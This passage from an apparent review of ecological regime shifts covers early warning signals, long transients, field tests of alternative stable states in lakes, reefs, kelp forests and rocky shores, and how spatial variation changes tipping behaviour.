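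Boettiger and Hastings simulated populations with an Allee effect, which were stable at high numbers but died out below a threshold. Conditions stayed constant, so no population was approaching a fold, but some eventually collapsed by chance. They examined the data from just before each of 266 such collapses. Variance and correlation were more likely to be rising there than in simulations chosen without regard to whether they collapsed.

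Because the population tends to return to its usual size, chance can push it to the threshold only through a quick run of losses. Successive measurements during that run are low and falling, which raises both the correlation and the variance in the last part of the record.

Boettiger and Hastings argue that the later collapse of these populations does not show that the warnings were correct, because at the time of the warning each population was still more likely to recover than to collapse. Cutting off the end of every record would not fix the problem, because nobody knows exactly where a chance run began. In a system that is approaching a fold, the cut could also remove part of the true signal.

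A more demanding statistical method avoided the error in these simulations. It fitted a model of a system approaching a fold and estimated the speed of approach. None of the 266 estimates differed from zero. Boettiger and Hastings caution that this result does not make the method immune to the bias. Replicated experiments avoid the bias altogether because they include both the copies that survive and those that collapse.

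False alarms matter even more when few of the monitored systems are in danger. Suppose 50 of 1,000 lakes are approaching a fold, and an indicator detects 90% of them but also goes off in 20% of the others. It flags 45 lakes correctly and 190 wrongly, so about four in five alarms are false. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), by the same two researchers, recommends estimating both error rates from the data before relying on any signal. It found that reliable detection with summary statistics such as variance could be difficult even under favourable assumptions.

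### Hits and false alarms so far

The best field evidence comes from lakes. In the experiment that Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe, Carpenter and colleagues gradually increased predation by fish-eating fish in a Wisconsin lake until its food web shifted, and variance and correlation rose before the shift. A sediment record from another lake contained "flickering", or brief swings between clear and turbid conditions, years before the lake turned turbid for good. Flickering is closer to direct evidence of two states than slowing is, although a fluctuating driver could also cause it.

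The evidence from routine monitoring is weaker. A study of plankton in nine lakes around the world found that the standard indicators preceded some of the known changes, missed others, and sometimes gave false alarms. Seasons, outside disturbances and infrequent sampling obscured the trends, and some of the changes were probably not the kind that follow slowing recovery. Combining several indicators with machine learning improved the predictions only modestly.

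Warning signs are even harder to detect on coral reefs, because heatwaves, storms and disease often cause their declines. A few reef studies found a rising correlation in coral cover before mass deaths, but the rise was not statistically significant.

Some transitions happen without slowing, and in some cases recovery even speeds up. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe such cases in their review, so "necessary" is too strong when they call the signals "necessary but not sufficient" for an approaching transition. In one model where recovery speeds up, the basin of attraction narrows instead of flattening as conditions worsen, so variance and correlation fall before the collapse.

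They also report that tests on collapses that have not yet happened remain rare, although conservationists need this kind of forecast. *No evidence of critical slowing down in two endangered Hawaiian honeycreepers* found no warning signals in either bird species, but notes that managers, unlike people who analyse simulations, do not know which populations are about to crash. The result is only mildly reassuring because such tests have missed other collapses.

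### States that last without being stable

Very slow recovery can look like no recovery. At r = 0.07, a small disturbance takes about 10 time units to shrink by half, compared with about a third of a time unit at r = 2.1. Someone who observed the slower lake for 5 time units might conclude that it was stuck in a new state. In other systems, the observed state stays almost the same for a long time, then changes quickly.

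*Transient phenomena in ecology* (Hastings, Abbott and colleagues, 2018) describes several ways such long transients arise. One is a slow passage near an unstable state. In the lake equation, this happens only if the lake starts almost exactly on the border between the basins. It happens more easily in systems with more than one state variable, because an unstable state can attract the system from some directions and repel it in others. The system approaches that state, stays near it for a while, and then leaves. The time it spends there is roughly proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the rate at which small departures from the state grow.

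In the laboratory, some flour beetle populations stayed almost constant for about 15 generations before large oscillations began. *Long transients in ecology* (Morozov, Abbott and colleagues, 2020) attributes this to the populations starting near an unstable state, which also appears in a model that closely fits the beetles. The constant phase lasted far longer than the one turnover that ecologists require as a minimum, so even a sensible observation period could have led to the wrong conclusion that the populations were stable.

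A system can also linger where a stable state has just disappeared. Mathematicians call the remnant a ghost. The simplest example is:

dx/dt = m + x²

When m is negative, there is a stable state at −√(−m) and an unstable one at +√(−m). They meet at m = 0, which is the fold, and for positive m neither exists. But if m is small, x still rises very slowly near zero. Adding up the time spent at each point gives the total passage time:

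∫ dx/(m + x²) = π/√m

The integral runs from far below zero to far above it. The passage takes about 31 time units at m = 0.01 and about 314 at m = 0.0001, so the system appears stable for longer when it is closer to the fold it has passed.

The lake with b = 1 behaves the same way. Suppose it has settled at x = 0.62 under a load of 0.60. If the load rises to 0.67, just past the fold, the lake takes about 15 time units to reach x = 1.2, or more than 50 if the load rises only to 0.661. For most of that time the manager can still prevent the shift by cutting the load back to 0.60. This restores the border at x = 0.90, and a lake that has not yet passed that border returns to the clear state.

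Hastings and colleagues cite a study of about 70 shallow Dutch lakes in which a temporary fall in water level let plants spread and clear the water. When the water rose again, some lakes turned turbid at once, while others stayed clear for more than four years. They interpret the delay as a ghost of the clear state, which assumes that the clear state was no longer stable at the higher water level. If it was still weakly stable, disturbances could have ended it in different lakes at different times, producing much the same record.

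Slow variables can also produce long transients. In a predator–prey model that Hastings and colleagues present, making the predator a hundred times slower turns small, regular cycles into long periods of nearly constant prey numbers separated by sudden jumps. The spruce budworm is a field example, with foliage as the slow variable. The insect can remain scarce for many generations and then break out without any outside trigger.

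### How to tell a transient from a stable state

Longer observation is the simplest test, but π/√m has no upper limit, so no fixed waiting time is always enough. The right period also depends on how slowly the system normally varies. In *Alternative stable states in inherently unstable systems*, Mushet, McKenna and McLean (2019) point out that North America's prairie wetlands move between dry land and open water over wet and dry periods that can last decades. They suggest treating the whole cycle as the stable state. A team that watched for only five years might instead report whichever phase it saw as the stable state. A similar problem arises with how slowly people regain skills, discussed under "What happens when people lose access to AI?"

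Disturbing the system in both directions can give an answer sooner, because a stable state recovers from a small push either way. With m = 0.01, a system pushed from zero down to x = −0.3 moves back up at an initial rate of 0.10, which looks like recovery. If pushed up to x = +0.3, it moves farther from zero at the same initial rate. An experimenter who only pushed it down would mistake the ghost for a stable state. With several state variables, the experimenter has to disturb more than one of them, because a system near an unstable state recovers from some disturbances but not others.

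Researchers can also measure drift, the average change from one observation to the next at each value of the state. Around a stable state, the system tends to rise when it is below that state and fall when it is above. Near the ghost, x always rises, by at least m per time unit. At m = 0.01, a careful experiment might detect this, especially with many copies of the system. At m = 0.0001, measurement error could easily hide the drift, so the ghosts that last longest are also the hardest to recognise. When a slow variable is responsible, measuring that variable directly is better. For example, a constant number of budworms is no evidence that the forest has settled if the foliage is still growing back.

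## How often do claimed regime shifts in nature survive testing?

Ecologists use "regime shift" for a large, lasting change in an ecosystem, whether or not the ecosystem has two stable states. A few teams have tested for two stable states by manipulating whole lakes, patches of reef and stretches of shore, and others have followed a lake or a coast through a collapse and a recovery. Some of these cases support alternative states, but most leave at least one rival explanation open, usually because something else changed at the same time or because the dominant organisms live longer than research projects last.

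### Lakes

In Peter Lake, Michigan, Carpenter, Cole and colleagues saw variance and correlation rise before the food web shifted (*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, 2011). Small, plankton-eating fish dominated the lake at first. Over three years the team gradually added largemouth bass, which eat the small fish. An adjacent lake, monitored as a reference, had the same weather and did not shift, so weather is an unlikely cause of the change in Peter Lake.

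The experiment shows that adding predators can transform a food web, but not that both food webs could persist under the same conditions. To show that, the team would have had to stop adding bass and wait for the bass population to turn over at least once, and largemouth bass can live for more than ten years. The team also manipulated only one lake and did not try to reverse the change. It set out to test warning signals, and the experiment is much better evidence about those than about bistability.

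Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands comes closer to a test for discontinuity, because its phosphorus rose and later fell. In *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes*, Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues reconstructed the lake's history from several decades of monitoring. Its stoneworts disappeared in the late 1960s, when phosphorus was above 0.20 milligrams per litre, and returned only when phosphorus was below 0.10.

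The lake recovered slowly after its phosphorus load fell in 1979 from more than 3 grams per square metre of lake a year to about 1. Algae declined promptly, but the water stayed murky because wind and bream, a fish that feeds in the mud, kept stirring up the bottom. Stoneworts later recolonised the shallowest parts, and for some years the water was clear above the plants and murky elsewhere. Then commercial fishing cut the bream from about 120 to 40 kilograms per hectare. The plants spread into deeper water, zebra mussels came back and filtered it, and from 1996 the whole lake was clear.

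Ibelings and colleagues interpret this as clear hysteresis, but much of the case depends on the first few years of the record. Phosphorus measurements began only in 1969, so they estimated the 1967 value from the water's chemical oxygen demand. They estimated stonewort cover in the 1960s from the number of plant-eating birds on the lake. Stonewort cover was also already declining in the last years of the clear period, so the apparent hysteresis may instead be lag, with the plants dying off slowly at a phosphorus concentration they could not have survived for long.

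Other conditions had changed by the time the plants returned. Managers had flushed the lake with low-phosphorus water every winter since 1979, and several severe winters had ended the dominance of cyanobacteria. Loose sediment that wind and fish easily stir up can also accumulate during turbid years. So even at the same phosphorus concentration, conditions in the lake in the early 1980s differed from those in 1967. Ibelings and colleagues accept that field data alone could not formally demonstrate cause and effect.

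There is better evidence that Lake Veluwe's recovered clear state is stable. Large-scale dredging and record rainfall clouded the water in 2002, and it was clear again from 2003. But this tests only the clear state, and nobody has shown that the lake would stay turbid under today's load once it became turbid.

Fish removals are a more direct test, because managers change the state of a lake and then leave it alone. Schröder and colleagues reviewed one such removal in a lake of 110 square kilometres, where blooms of cyanobacteria had not returned after three years. But the fish live for about ten years, so this covered only a third of the time the population takes to turn over. They also reviewed an evaluation of 18 projects in shallow Dutch lakes, followed for four to eight years. These lakes became partly or completely turbid again, including, eventually, the most stable of them, Zwemlust.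 Schröder and colleagues count this return as evidence against alternative states.

That conclusion applies only at the nutrient loads those lakes had. In the lake equation with b = 1, a load of 0.7 allows only the turbid state. If a fish removal lowers x to 0.50 in such a lake, x takes about 7 time units to climb back to 1.2, because it passes slowly through the region where the clear state used to be. Managers would see several good years followed by a relapse, and might wrongly take the good years as evidence that the clear state was stable. Despite the relapse, the lake might still have two stable states at a load of 0.5. Repeating the removal after cutting the load would help to settle whether it does.

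### Coral reefs

On many damaged reefs, macroalgae (large seaweeds) have replaced coral. Models have often explained this as a shift between stable states. When coral dies, fish have more surface to graze, so they graze each patch less and seaweed grows faster than they eat it. But Briggs, Adam and colleagues (2018) point out in *Macroalgae size refuge from herbivory promotes alternative stable states on coral reefs* that grazing fish often become more numerous after coral declines, so the grazing on each patch may not decrease at all.

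They modelled a different feedback, in which seaweed becomes too tough to eat as it matures. One common Pacific species, *Turbinaria ornata*, resists grazers once it is about 2 centimetres tall. They ran two versions of their model with 20,000 random combinations of growth, death and settlement rates. Two stable states appeared at some level of grazing in about 6% of the combinations when fish could eat seaweed of any size, and in about 75% when fish could eat only young seaweed.

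The 75% figure describes the model and is not an estimate of how many reefs are bistable, because the researchers drew each rate evenly from the range that reefs around the world might show and left out combinations in which coral or seaweed always won. The version with edible seaweed rarely had two states, yet in about 70% of the combinations it went from mostly coral to mostly seaweed over a narrow range of grazing. A reef could therefore collapse abruptly as fishing increased and recover just as abruptly when fishing was cut.

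In 2019, Schmitt, Holbrook and colleagues reported field experiments at Moorea in French Polynesia in *Experimental support for alternative attractors on coral reefs*. They found hysteresis: the level of grazing that kept seaweed from establishing was not enough to remove mature seaweed. Natural grazing in the island's lagoon fell between the levels needed for prevention and removal, so seaweed could persist there once established. On the fore reef, the outer slope facing the ocean, grazing was too heavy for even established seaweed to persist. This fits the island's recent history, in which the lagoon and the fore reef responded differently to disturbances.

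Moorea is probably the strongest reef case, because the researchers measured where the natural system lies relative to the bistable range. They also found a habitat outside that range, which would be less likely if the experiment were biased toward finding two states. However, they directly tested only the seaweed. They partly inferred that coral would form the other stable state, since corals can live for decades and would need that long to replace themselves.

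Dudgeon, Aronson and colleagues (2010), in *Phase shifts and stable states on coral reefs*, argued that the evidence fits phase shifts, a simpler account than alternative stable states. In a phase shift, the community changes after the environment changes, and each environment has only one stable community. Disease, warming, storms and fishing have changed conditions on reefs, and in most places those conditions have not returned to what they were. Hysteresis can't be tested on a reef that stays covered in seaweed while its grazers are still missing.

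This objection is sound for most claims based on reef surveys. The Moorea experiments refute it for one lagoon, but their result for the fore reef is consistent with it. If two habitats on the same island can differ, a general verdict on coral reefs may be the wrong goal.

### Kelp forests

The largest data set on a marine hysteresis loop covers sea urchins, which can graze a kelp forest down to bare rock, called a barren. Ling, Scheibling and colleagues (2015), in *Global regime shift dynamics of catastrophic sea urchin overgrazing*, combined counts from 10,901 sampling squares in 13 reef systems with the results of 57 field manipulations. Kelp gave way to barrens at a high urchin biomass and came back only when the biomass fell to about a tenth of that level.

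Most of those sampling squares show different places, whereas a test for discontinuity must follow one place as urchin density rises and then falls. Suppose that exposed reefs lose their kelp at 1,000 grams of urchins per square metre and sheltered reefs at 200, and that both recover at the same values when urchins decline. If the collapses in a data set came mostly from exposed reefs and the recoveries mostly from sheltered ones, the data would show a fivefold gap between the collapse and recovery thresholds even though neither type of reef had hysteresis. The manipulations are better evidence because they change urchin density at a given site. But if an experimenter removes nearly every urchin from a barren and kelp returns, the highest urchin density that allows recovery is still unknown.

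Urchins also may not be a driver. A diver can set their number over a few months, but over decades kelp affects how well they grow and how many survive. Plotting kelp against urchins over that longer period has the same weakness as plotting Lake Veluwe's stoneworts against its phosphorus concentration. The driver would be something like the number of urchin predators or the catch of an urchin fishery. Still, a tenfold gap is hard to explain without hysteresis, which seems likely at some of these sites, though the size of the gap at any one site is much less certain.

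Recent collapses have been harder to interpret because several drivers changed at the same time. *Marine heat wave and multiple stressors tip bull kelp forest* (Rogers-Bennett and Catton, 2019) used twenty years of surveys to reconstruct the loss of more than 90% of the kelp canopy along more than 350 kilometres of the northern California coast. Sea stars, some of which eat urchins, began dying in 2013. The ocean was unusually warm from 2014 to 2017, and urchin barrens spread from 2015. The kelp may have failed to return soon afterward because the ecosystem had entered a second stable state, or because the sea stars were missing.

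New England has come closer to a reversal. A fishery removed large numbers of urchins, which allowed kelp to recover, but Suskiewicz, Byrnes and colleagues (2024), in *Ocean warming undermines the recovery resilience of New England kelp forests*, found that warming has since weakened that recovery. Because the water had warmed by the time urchin numbers, the original driver, fell back, a patchy recovery is poor evidence for or against hysteresis.

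In some warming regions, kelp gives way to low mats of turf algae rather than to bare rock. The mats trap sediment and leave kelp spores little room to settle. These feedbacks could create a second stable state, but whether they do is unknown. In an Australian experiment that Schröder and colleagues reviewed, researchers cleared 2-square-metre patches of kelp and of turf, and both had grown back within six months. Patches that small can refill quickly from their surroundings, so the result may not apply to a coast that has lost most of its kelp.

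### Mussels and rockweed in the Gulf of Maine

*Do alternate stable community states exist in the Gulf of Maine rocky intertidal zone?* (Bertness, Trussell and colleagues, 2002) attributes the region's mussel beds and seaweed stands to differences in water flow. In this account, crabs, snails and other predators control mussels in calm water, which leaves the rock to *Ascophyllum*, a long-lived rockweed. In fast water the predators do badly and mussels take over. In the paper's experiment, neither community had grown back after two and a half years.

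Peter Petraitis's team tested whether the same sheltered shore could hold either community, in an experiment described in the dataset paper *Barnacle, fucoid, and mussel recruitment in the Gulf of Maine* (2009). In 1996 the team cleared circles in *Ascophyllum* stands at 12 sites on Swan's Island, Maine, to imitate the scars that winter ice leaves. Each site had four clearings, 1 to 8 metres across, and an untouched control plot. The team scraped the clearings again that winter and then left them alone, without cages to keep predators out.

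It compared the experimental plots in 2005 with 52 established mussel beds and rockweed stands elsewhere along the coast. It fitted a statistical classifier to distinguish these communities by their species, then applied the classifier to the plots. All the controls and most of the 1-metre clearings still counted as stands containing *Ascophyllum*. Only one of the 32 larger clearings did, while 12 had become mussel beds and 19 had become stands of *Fucus*, a shorter-lived rockweed.

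The team concluded that mussel beds and rockweed stands are alternative stable states. The effect of size is good evidence that a large disturbance can cause a change that a small one cannot, and the controls rule out a general decline of *Ascophyllum* over those nine years. The evidence from the mussel beds is weaker. Only four of the twelve had more than 40% mussel cover, and all twelve were in north-facing bays, while *Fucus* took over most clearings in south-facing bays. The team found no consistent difference in predators or in the arrival of young mussels between the two sets of bays, and suspected that *Fucus* had a head start in the south-facing bays because more of it grew nearby. An unmeasured difference between the bays could also explain why mussels grew in one set and *Fucus* in the other.

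The main difficulty is duration, because *Ascophyllum* stands probably persist for hundreds of years and nine years is a small fraction of a turnover by the standard that Schröder and colleagues use. Anticipating this kind of objection, the team argued first that most species in the plots live only a few years and had replaced themselves. They also argued that turnover does not distinguish stable states from long transients, since some passing stages of regrowth can replace themselves too. Both points are fair, but the second weakens the team's own evidence as much as anyone else's.

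The researchers also raised the possibility that the old *Ascophyllum* stands are relics from before a grazing snail, *Littorina littorea*, reached the Gulf of Maine in 1858. Very few young *Ascophyllum* survive where the snail is present. If so, the experiment would have to be reinterpreted. *Ascophyllum* would be failing to return to large clearings because conditions have changed, and the remaining stands could be slowly disappearing.

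The University of Maine's *New paper on intertidal alternate states* summarises a much longer experiment, which Bruce Menge and colleagues began in an *Ascophyllum* community in 1974. A *Fucus* canopy that they induced was still there 38 years later. *Fucus* plants live for only a few years, so the canopy must have replaced itself many times. It passes the turnover test for the life span of *Fucus*, but still not for that of *Ascophyllum*. Either a second stable state or *Ascophyllum* being a relic that can no longer reproduce well could explain why *Ascophyllum* did not return in those 38 years. Planting young *Ascophyllum* in a clearing while keeping the snails out could separate these explanations.

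The two accounts of the mussels are easier to reconcile. Petraitis's team accepts that predators and water flow determine the community at the extremes, and claims two possible states only for sheltered shores. In terms of the lake equation, one side studied the equivalent of loads below 0.39 and above 0.66, and the other says it found sites in between. How much of the coast lies in between is unresolved, because nobody had run a well-replicated experiment of this kind on more exposed shores when the team reported its results.

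### The tally of 35 experiments

Individual cases like these do not show how often such claims hold up, so Schröder and colleagues collected every relevant experiment they could find in publications up to 2004. Of the 35 experiments, 14 were inadequate tests. Thirteen of the other 21 supported alternative stable states (six with minor weaknesses) and eight found none.

Laboratory and field tests came out very differently. In the laboratory, 10 of 12 conclusive tests were positive. In the field, the figure was 3 of 9, and these are the nine:

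| System | What the researchers did | Observed for | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic salt marsh | Fenced out geese | 13 years | Plants did not return |
| Abandoned farm field | Excluded spiders for two years or more | 2–4 years | Plant diversity did not return |
| Tanks of snails and insects | Varied the starting numbers | 175 days | Two outcomes at intermediate productivity |
| Rocky shore with starfish and mussels | Removed starfish | Under 4 years | Original state returned |
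| Australian kelp and turf | Cleared patches | 6 months | Both returned |
| Shallow Dutch lakes | Removed fish | 4–8 years | Turbid water returned, partly or fully |
| Grassland turned to shrubs | Fenced out cattle | 39 years | Grass returned |
| Tanks of water plants | Removed the dominant plant | 4 months | The plant returned |
| Submerged tiles | Let animals colonise | 8 years | No community outlasted a turnover |

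The spider experiment included two lengths of disturbance. The spiders hunt grasshoppers, and without them a single herb, *Solidago rugosa*, came to dominate the plots. The mixture of plants recovered when the researchers had kept spiders out for only one year, but not after two years or more, as one would expect if the longer disturbance pushed the plots across a border between basins. But the plots covered 4 square metres, and because some of the plants are perennials, Schröder and colleagues estimated that the observation time covered only about one turnover.

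"Field" is also used broadly here, for any experiment in an uncontrolled climate. That includes two sets of outdoor tanks, one with a positive result and one with a negative. Without the tanks, 2 of 7 results are positive.

### Why did field tests support fewer claims?

Chance does not explain the gap very well. If laboratory and field systems were equally likely to test positive, a difference at least this large would occur about 3% of the time. This calculation treats the experiments as independent, which is not quite true because two of the laboratory successes are the yeast tests from a single paper.

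The difference could lie in the organisms. Laboratory researchers mostly used microbes, plankton and insects, while field researchers often worked with mussels, fish and other long-lived species. None of the long-lived animals gave a positive result. However, Schröder and colleagues saw no reason why a long life should prevent alternative states, and some experiments with long-lived plants did find them. Nearly all the short-lived animals were also studied in laboratories, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the organism from that of the setting.

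Some laboratory experiments may have found alternative stable states because they used artificial communities and excluded weather. If ordinary variation outdoors prevents second states from forming, even a flawless laboratory result would be weak evidence that they exist in lakes and reefs.

Schröder and colleagues also considered whether field researchers might stop too early, since field systems change slowly. They thought this unlikely to explain the gap because they had similar numbers of conclusive tests, 12 from the laboratory and 9 from the field. But inadequate tests were more common in the field (10 of 19) than in the laboratory (4 of 16), and the scoring rules are uneven for short experiments. A short experiment counts as negative if the original state returns, but as inadequate if the new state persists for less than a full turnover.

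The effect is clear in the 14 field experiments that disturbed a system and waited. In five, the original state came back, and these counted as negative. In the other nine, the new state was still there at the end, but only two counted as positive. Most of the remaining seven had not run for a full turnover.

The rule is sensible, but it means that 3 of 9 is probably too low an estimate of what longer experiments would find. With more time, the field total could have been anywhere from 3 of 19 (16%), if none of the ten inadequate tests had turned out positive, to 13 of 19 (68%), if all had. The same calculation for laboratory tests gives 63% to 88%. The two ranges barely overlap, so slow field systems could explain much of the gap only if nearly all the unfinished field experiments would have turned out positive. The grassland that recovered sometime between its 20th and 39th year without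 cattle is a reason to doubt that.

The marine results show that such a tally depends heavily on its date. Schröder and colleagues found no positive results among six marine tests; three were negative and three were inadequate. The Moorea experiments, the clearings on Swan's Island and the 38-year *Fucus* canopy all came later. They make it much harder to defend the suspicion, reasonable in 2005, that the sea rarely has alternative states.

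### Two wider surveys

Capon, Lynch and colleagues reviewed 135 papers whose titles or keywords referred to sudden or nonlinear change for *Regime shifts, thresholds and multiple stable states in freshwater ecosystems* (2015). They recorded what each paper measured, which pressures it considered, and whether the reported change was gradual, nonlinear, hysteretic or irreversible. They found little empirical evidence of regime shifts between alternative states. The main exception was the change between clear and turbid water in shallow temperate lakes.

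They note that their sample should have favoured such evidence because they searched for papers that used its vocabulary, which makes the result more damaging to the literature. It is weaker evidence about the ecosystems, since few of the papers had investigated cause and effect, and a claim that nobody has tested properly may still be true. Davidson and colleagues' later survey has weakened even the exception for shallow lakes.

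In *Thresholds for ecological responses to global change do not emerge from empirical data* (2020), Hillebrand, Donohue and colleagues looked more broadly for thresholds, using 36 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many earlier ones). These included more than 4,600 measured effects of pressures such as warming or added nutrients on natural communities. If thresholds are common, communities should respond little up to some level of pressure and much more beyond it. The researchers rarely detected this pattern, either within single meta-analyses or across all of them. Instead, responses became steadily larger and more variable as pressure increased.

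Pooling can hide thresholds, however, when each system has its own. For example, a large group of model lakes might have loss rates b spread evenly from 0.8 to 1.5. As the load rises, the lakes with b = 0.8 turn turbid at about 0.51, those with b = 1 at 0.66, and those with b = 1.5 at about 1.06. At a load of 0.7, a little over a third have tipped. The average nutrient level climbs gradually over the whole range, although each lake jumps. The responses would also become more variable as some lakes tipped and others did not, which partly matches what Hillebrand and colleagues found. Greater variability is weak support for hidden thresholds because communities that differ only in sensitivity would show it too.

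The survey also has little bearing on hysteresis, because most experiments of this kind apply a pressure and measure the response without then removing the pressure. A threshold could be a steep monostable response, and a bistable community that started well short of its fold might show no threshold in a short experiment. The survey does undermine the idea that managers can find one level of pressure below which ecosystems in general are safe.

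### Is there a usable base rate?

The simplest estimate is one third, since claimed regime shifts survived 3 of 9 conclusive field tests. With only nine experiments, the 95% interval runs from about 7% to 70%, even assuming they were a random sample of ecosystems.

Ecologists usually run these experiments where they already suspect two states, because they have seen a sudden change or know of a strong feedback. That should make the success rate higher than it would be for ecosystems in general. Other choices lower it, since researchers can easily pick conditions outside the range where two states exist, as happened in the snail tanks at low and high productivity, and short experiments can produce a negative result more easily than a positive one. Nobody knows which of these biases is larger.

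The tally also depends on how cases are counted. The 18 Dutch lake projects count as one negative result, while a single paper on yeast counts as two positive ones. If each lake counted separately, the field rate would drop to 3 of 26. Moorea could count as one success, or as a success in the lagoon and a failure on the fore reef.

The surveys justify some caution about field claims that rest on an abrupt change or a known feedback. When researchers tested promising systems, a substantial share had one stable state under the conditions tested, and many of the tests were inconclusive. A minority of field systems passed even under strict criteria, so the surveys give no reason to dismiss such claims. For a claim about a particular lake or reef, evidence about its own feedbacks and driver range should count for much more than any average. Estimating how common alternative states are among reefs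 would require choosing reefs without regard to their history, disturbing each one, and waiting several decades.

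## Can spatial variation prevent an abrupt shift?

Spatial variation can turn an abrupt shift into a gradual one, and in some models it prevents the collapse. The lake equation cannot represent this because it uses a single value of x for the whole lake, so every part reaches the fold at the same moment. A single value is reasonable for a small pond that the wind mixes every day. In a large lake or a savanna, conditions differ from place to place, and a change in one place mainly affects nearby areas.

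### Patches with different thresholds

Ten hypothetical, separate ponds follow the lake equation with b = 1 and receive the same regional nutrient load. Each also receives a local input from its own banks, which rises in steps of 0.02 from 0 in the first pond to 0.18 in the tenth. The tenth pond therefore turns turbid at a regional load of 0.48, while the first stays clear until 0.66. When the load falls again, the first pond clears at 0.39 and the tenth at 0.21.

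| Regional load | Turbid ponds as the load rises | Turbid ponds as the load falls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.57 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.67 | 10 | 10 |

When a pond tips, its nutrient level jumps by about 0.87, but the average over the ten ponds rises by less than 0.09. The average still follows a different path back because each pond has hysteresis.

Van Nes and Scheffer (2005), in *Implications of spatial heterogeneity for regime shifts in ecosystems*, ran three ecological models, each on a row of patches with uneven conditions. As long as almost nothing moved between patches, the total across all patches changed gradually and always showed hysteresis. That hysteresis can be hard to see, because if the patches' thresholds are spread over a range ten times as wide as each patch's own hysteresis, at most about one patch in ten is in a different state on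 the way back than it was under the same conditions on the way out.

Connections between patches can make the shift abrupt again. If water mixes quickly among the ten ponds, they share one nutrient level and behave like a single lake with the average local input of 0.09. All ten then turn turbid together when the regional load rises to 0.57, and clear when it falls to 0.30.

With weaker connections, the arrangement of the patches matters. Van Nes and Scheffer let organisms disperse between patches. When they scattered good and bad conditions at random, the overall response stayed abrupt, with nearly as much hysteresis as in a uniform landscape. This is probably because neighbours hold back the patches that would tip early, until enough have tipped to pull the rest along. When conditions changed smoothly from one end of the row to the other, the response was gradual. Hysteresis was much smaller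 and mostly confined to the period before the first patch tipped, after which each patch tipped the next.

Nijp and colleagues cite a later model in which the whole landscape also recovered gradually and without hysteresis, under assumptions they consider realistic. They also simulated drought on a square kilometre of rolling Californian hills with only 16 metres of relief. On a straight slope, vegetation showed substantial hysteresis and returned suddenly once rainfall reached 225 mm a year. On the hills, decline and recovery were both very gradual, and some plants survived at 75 mm.

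The hills give each patch its own threshold and also affect how water moves between patches. When plants on the upper slopes die, more water runs down to the hollows, so the plants there do better and can later recolonise the slopes. Field observations partly fit this account. Nijp and colleagues cite a study of a semi-arid grass in which differences in elevation of 0.2 to 3 metres were enough to preserve some cover after a drought. Those observations show that refuges exist, but not that the grassland would have collapsed without them.

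### Fronts that move

How one patch tips the next is easier to see in a uniform landscape whose two halves start in different states. Van de Leemput, van Nes and Scheffer (2015), in *Resilience of Alternative States in Spatially Extended Ecosystems*, modelled a harvested population that spreads at random along a line. When the maximum death rate is between about 1.79 and 2.60, any small, isolated stretch of the line can have either a high or a low biomass.

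Where the two halves meet, movement evens out the biomass, while local growth and death pull each point back toward one state or the other. The pull toward one state is usually stronger, so that state spreads until it occupies the whole line. The high-biomass state spreads if the death rate is below 2.3487, and the low-biomass state does if the rate is higher. At exactly 2.3487, which Van de Leemput and colleagues call the Maxwell point, the boundary between the states doesn't move.

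The lake equation also has a Maxwell point if the nutrient spreads slowly through a large, uniform lake. With one state variable, the front stands still when:

∫ (a − bx + x⁸/(1 + x⁸)) dx = 0

The integral runs from the clear state to the turbid one. Losses exceed gains before the border, and gains exceed losses after it. The integral is zero when these two differences cancel. With b = 1, this happens at a load of about 0.52. At a load of 0.45, an isolated turbid pond would stay turbid, but in a large lake the clear water would spread into the turbid water. At 0.60, the turbid water would spread instead.

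Nolting and Abbott's lake, at a load of 0.53, is just past this point. If the lake were large, the turbid water would slowly spread, even though the clear state recovers faster from small disturbances.

The Maxwell point also determines whether a local disturbance shrinks or spreads. In a very large clear lake with a load below 0.52, a turbid patch of any size shrinks and disappears. Above 0.52, a patch that exceeds a critical size grows until it covers the lake. The critical size is largest just past the Maxwell point, where the front also moves most slowly. The lake's resistance to local disturbances therefore stays high as the load rises, then drops steeply at 0.52, well before the fold at 0.66. A disturbance that affects the whole lake at once, such as a change in water level, can still tip it at a lower load.

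Van de Leemput and colleagues conclude that hysteresis may mostly disappear in large landscapes. If local disturbances are common, one will soon start a front, so the landscape shifts near the Maxwell point whether the driver is rising or falling. The shift can take a long time because the front has to cross the landscape. The total across the landscape would then change slowly, even though the driver is constant and each place changes state quickly as the front passes.

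In the same model, small restoration projects can fail because the remaining degraded area expands again. In one simulated landscape past its Maxwell point, managers would have to restore more than 90% of the area to prevent this.

Lake Veluwe was partly clear and partly murky for some years before all of it cleared, and the boundary between the two states may have been a moving front. In 1993 researchers took the clear patches as a sign that the two states could coexist stably. Van de Leemput and colleagues interpret the plants' later spread as a front that had been moving all along. But fishing reduced the bream population during the same period, so the front may have moved because conditions changed. The spread is good evidence that the 1993 boundary was temporary, but weaker evidence that the clear state would have spread through the whole lake without the fishing.

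In the model, a front can also stop where it meets an area in which organisms or nutrients spread faster, especially if the system is near its Maxwell point. If a condition such as rainfall varies smoothly across the landscape, the front settles where that condition crosses the Maxwell point. If the climate changes, the front moves gradually, and it moves back if the change reverses. This can produce a sharp border between forest and savanna with no hysteresis in the total area of either, although isolated plots near the border could hold either.

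### Patterns that postpone collapse

Vegetation in dry regions often forms regular stripes, spots or mazes separated by bare ground. *Evasion of tipping in complex systems through spatial pattern formation* (Rietkerk, Bastiaansen and colleagues, 2021) argues that these patterns can be a way to avoid collapse. Ecologists used to interpret them as a warning of it.

The mechanism is a feedback that helps nearby plants but deprives those farther away of water. Rain soaks into the soil more easily where plants grow, and the plants also draw in water from the surrounding ground. As rainfall declines, an even plant cover can therefore become unstable and break up into clumps, each drawing water from the bare ground around it. These are called Turing patterns, after Alan Turing, who first analysed this kind of instability.

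A simple dryland model gives a condition for when this happens. In suitable units, P is the amount of vegetation, W is the water, A is the rainfall and M is the death rate of the plants:

dP/dt = WP² − MP

dW/dt = A − W − WP²

An even cover can persist only if W = M/P, which requires a rainfall of A = M(P + 1/P). The minimum is 2M, at P = 1. Below that rainfall, called the fold, an even cover collapses to bare soil. With the realistic value M = 0.45, the fold is at A = 0.90.

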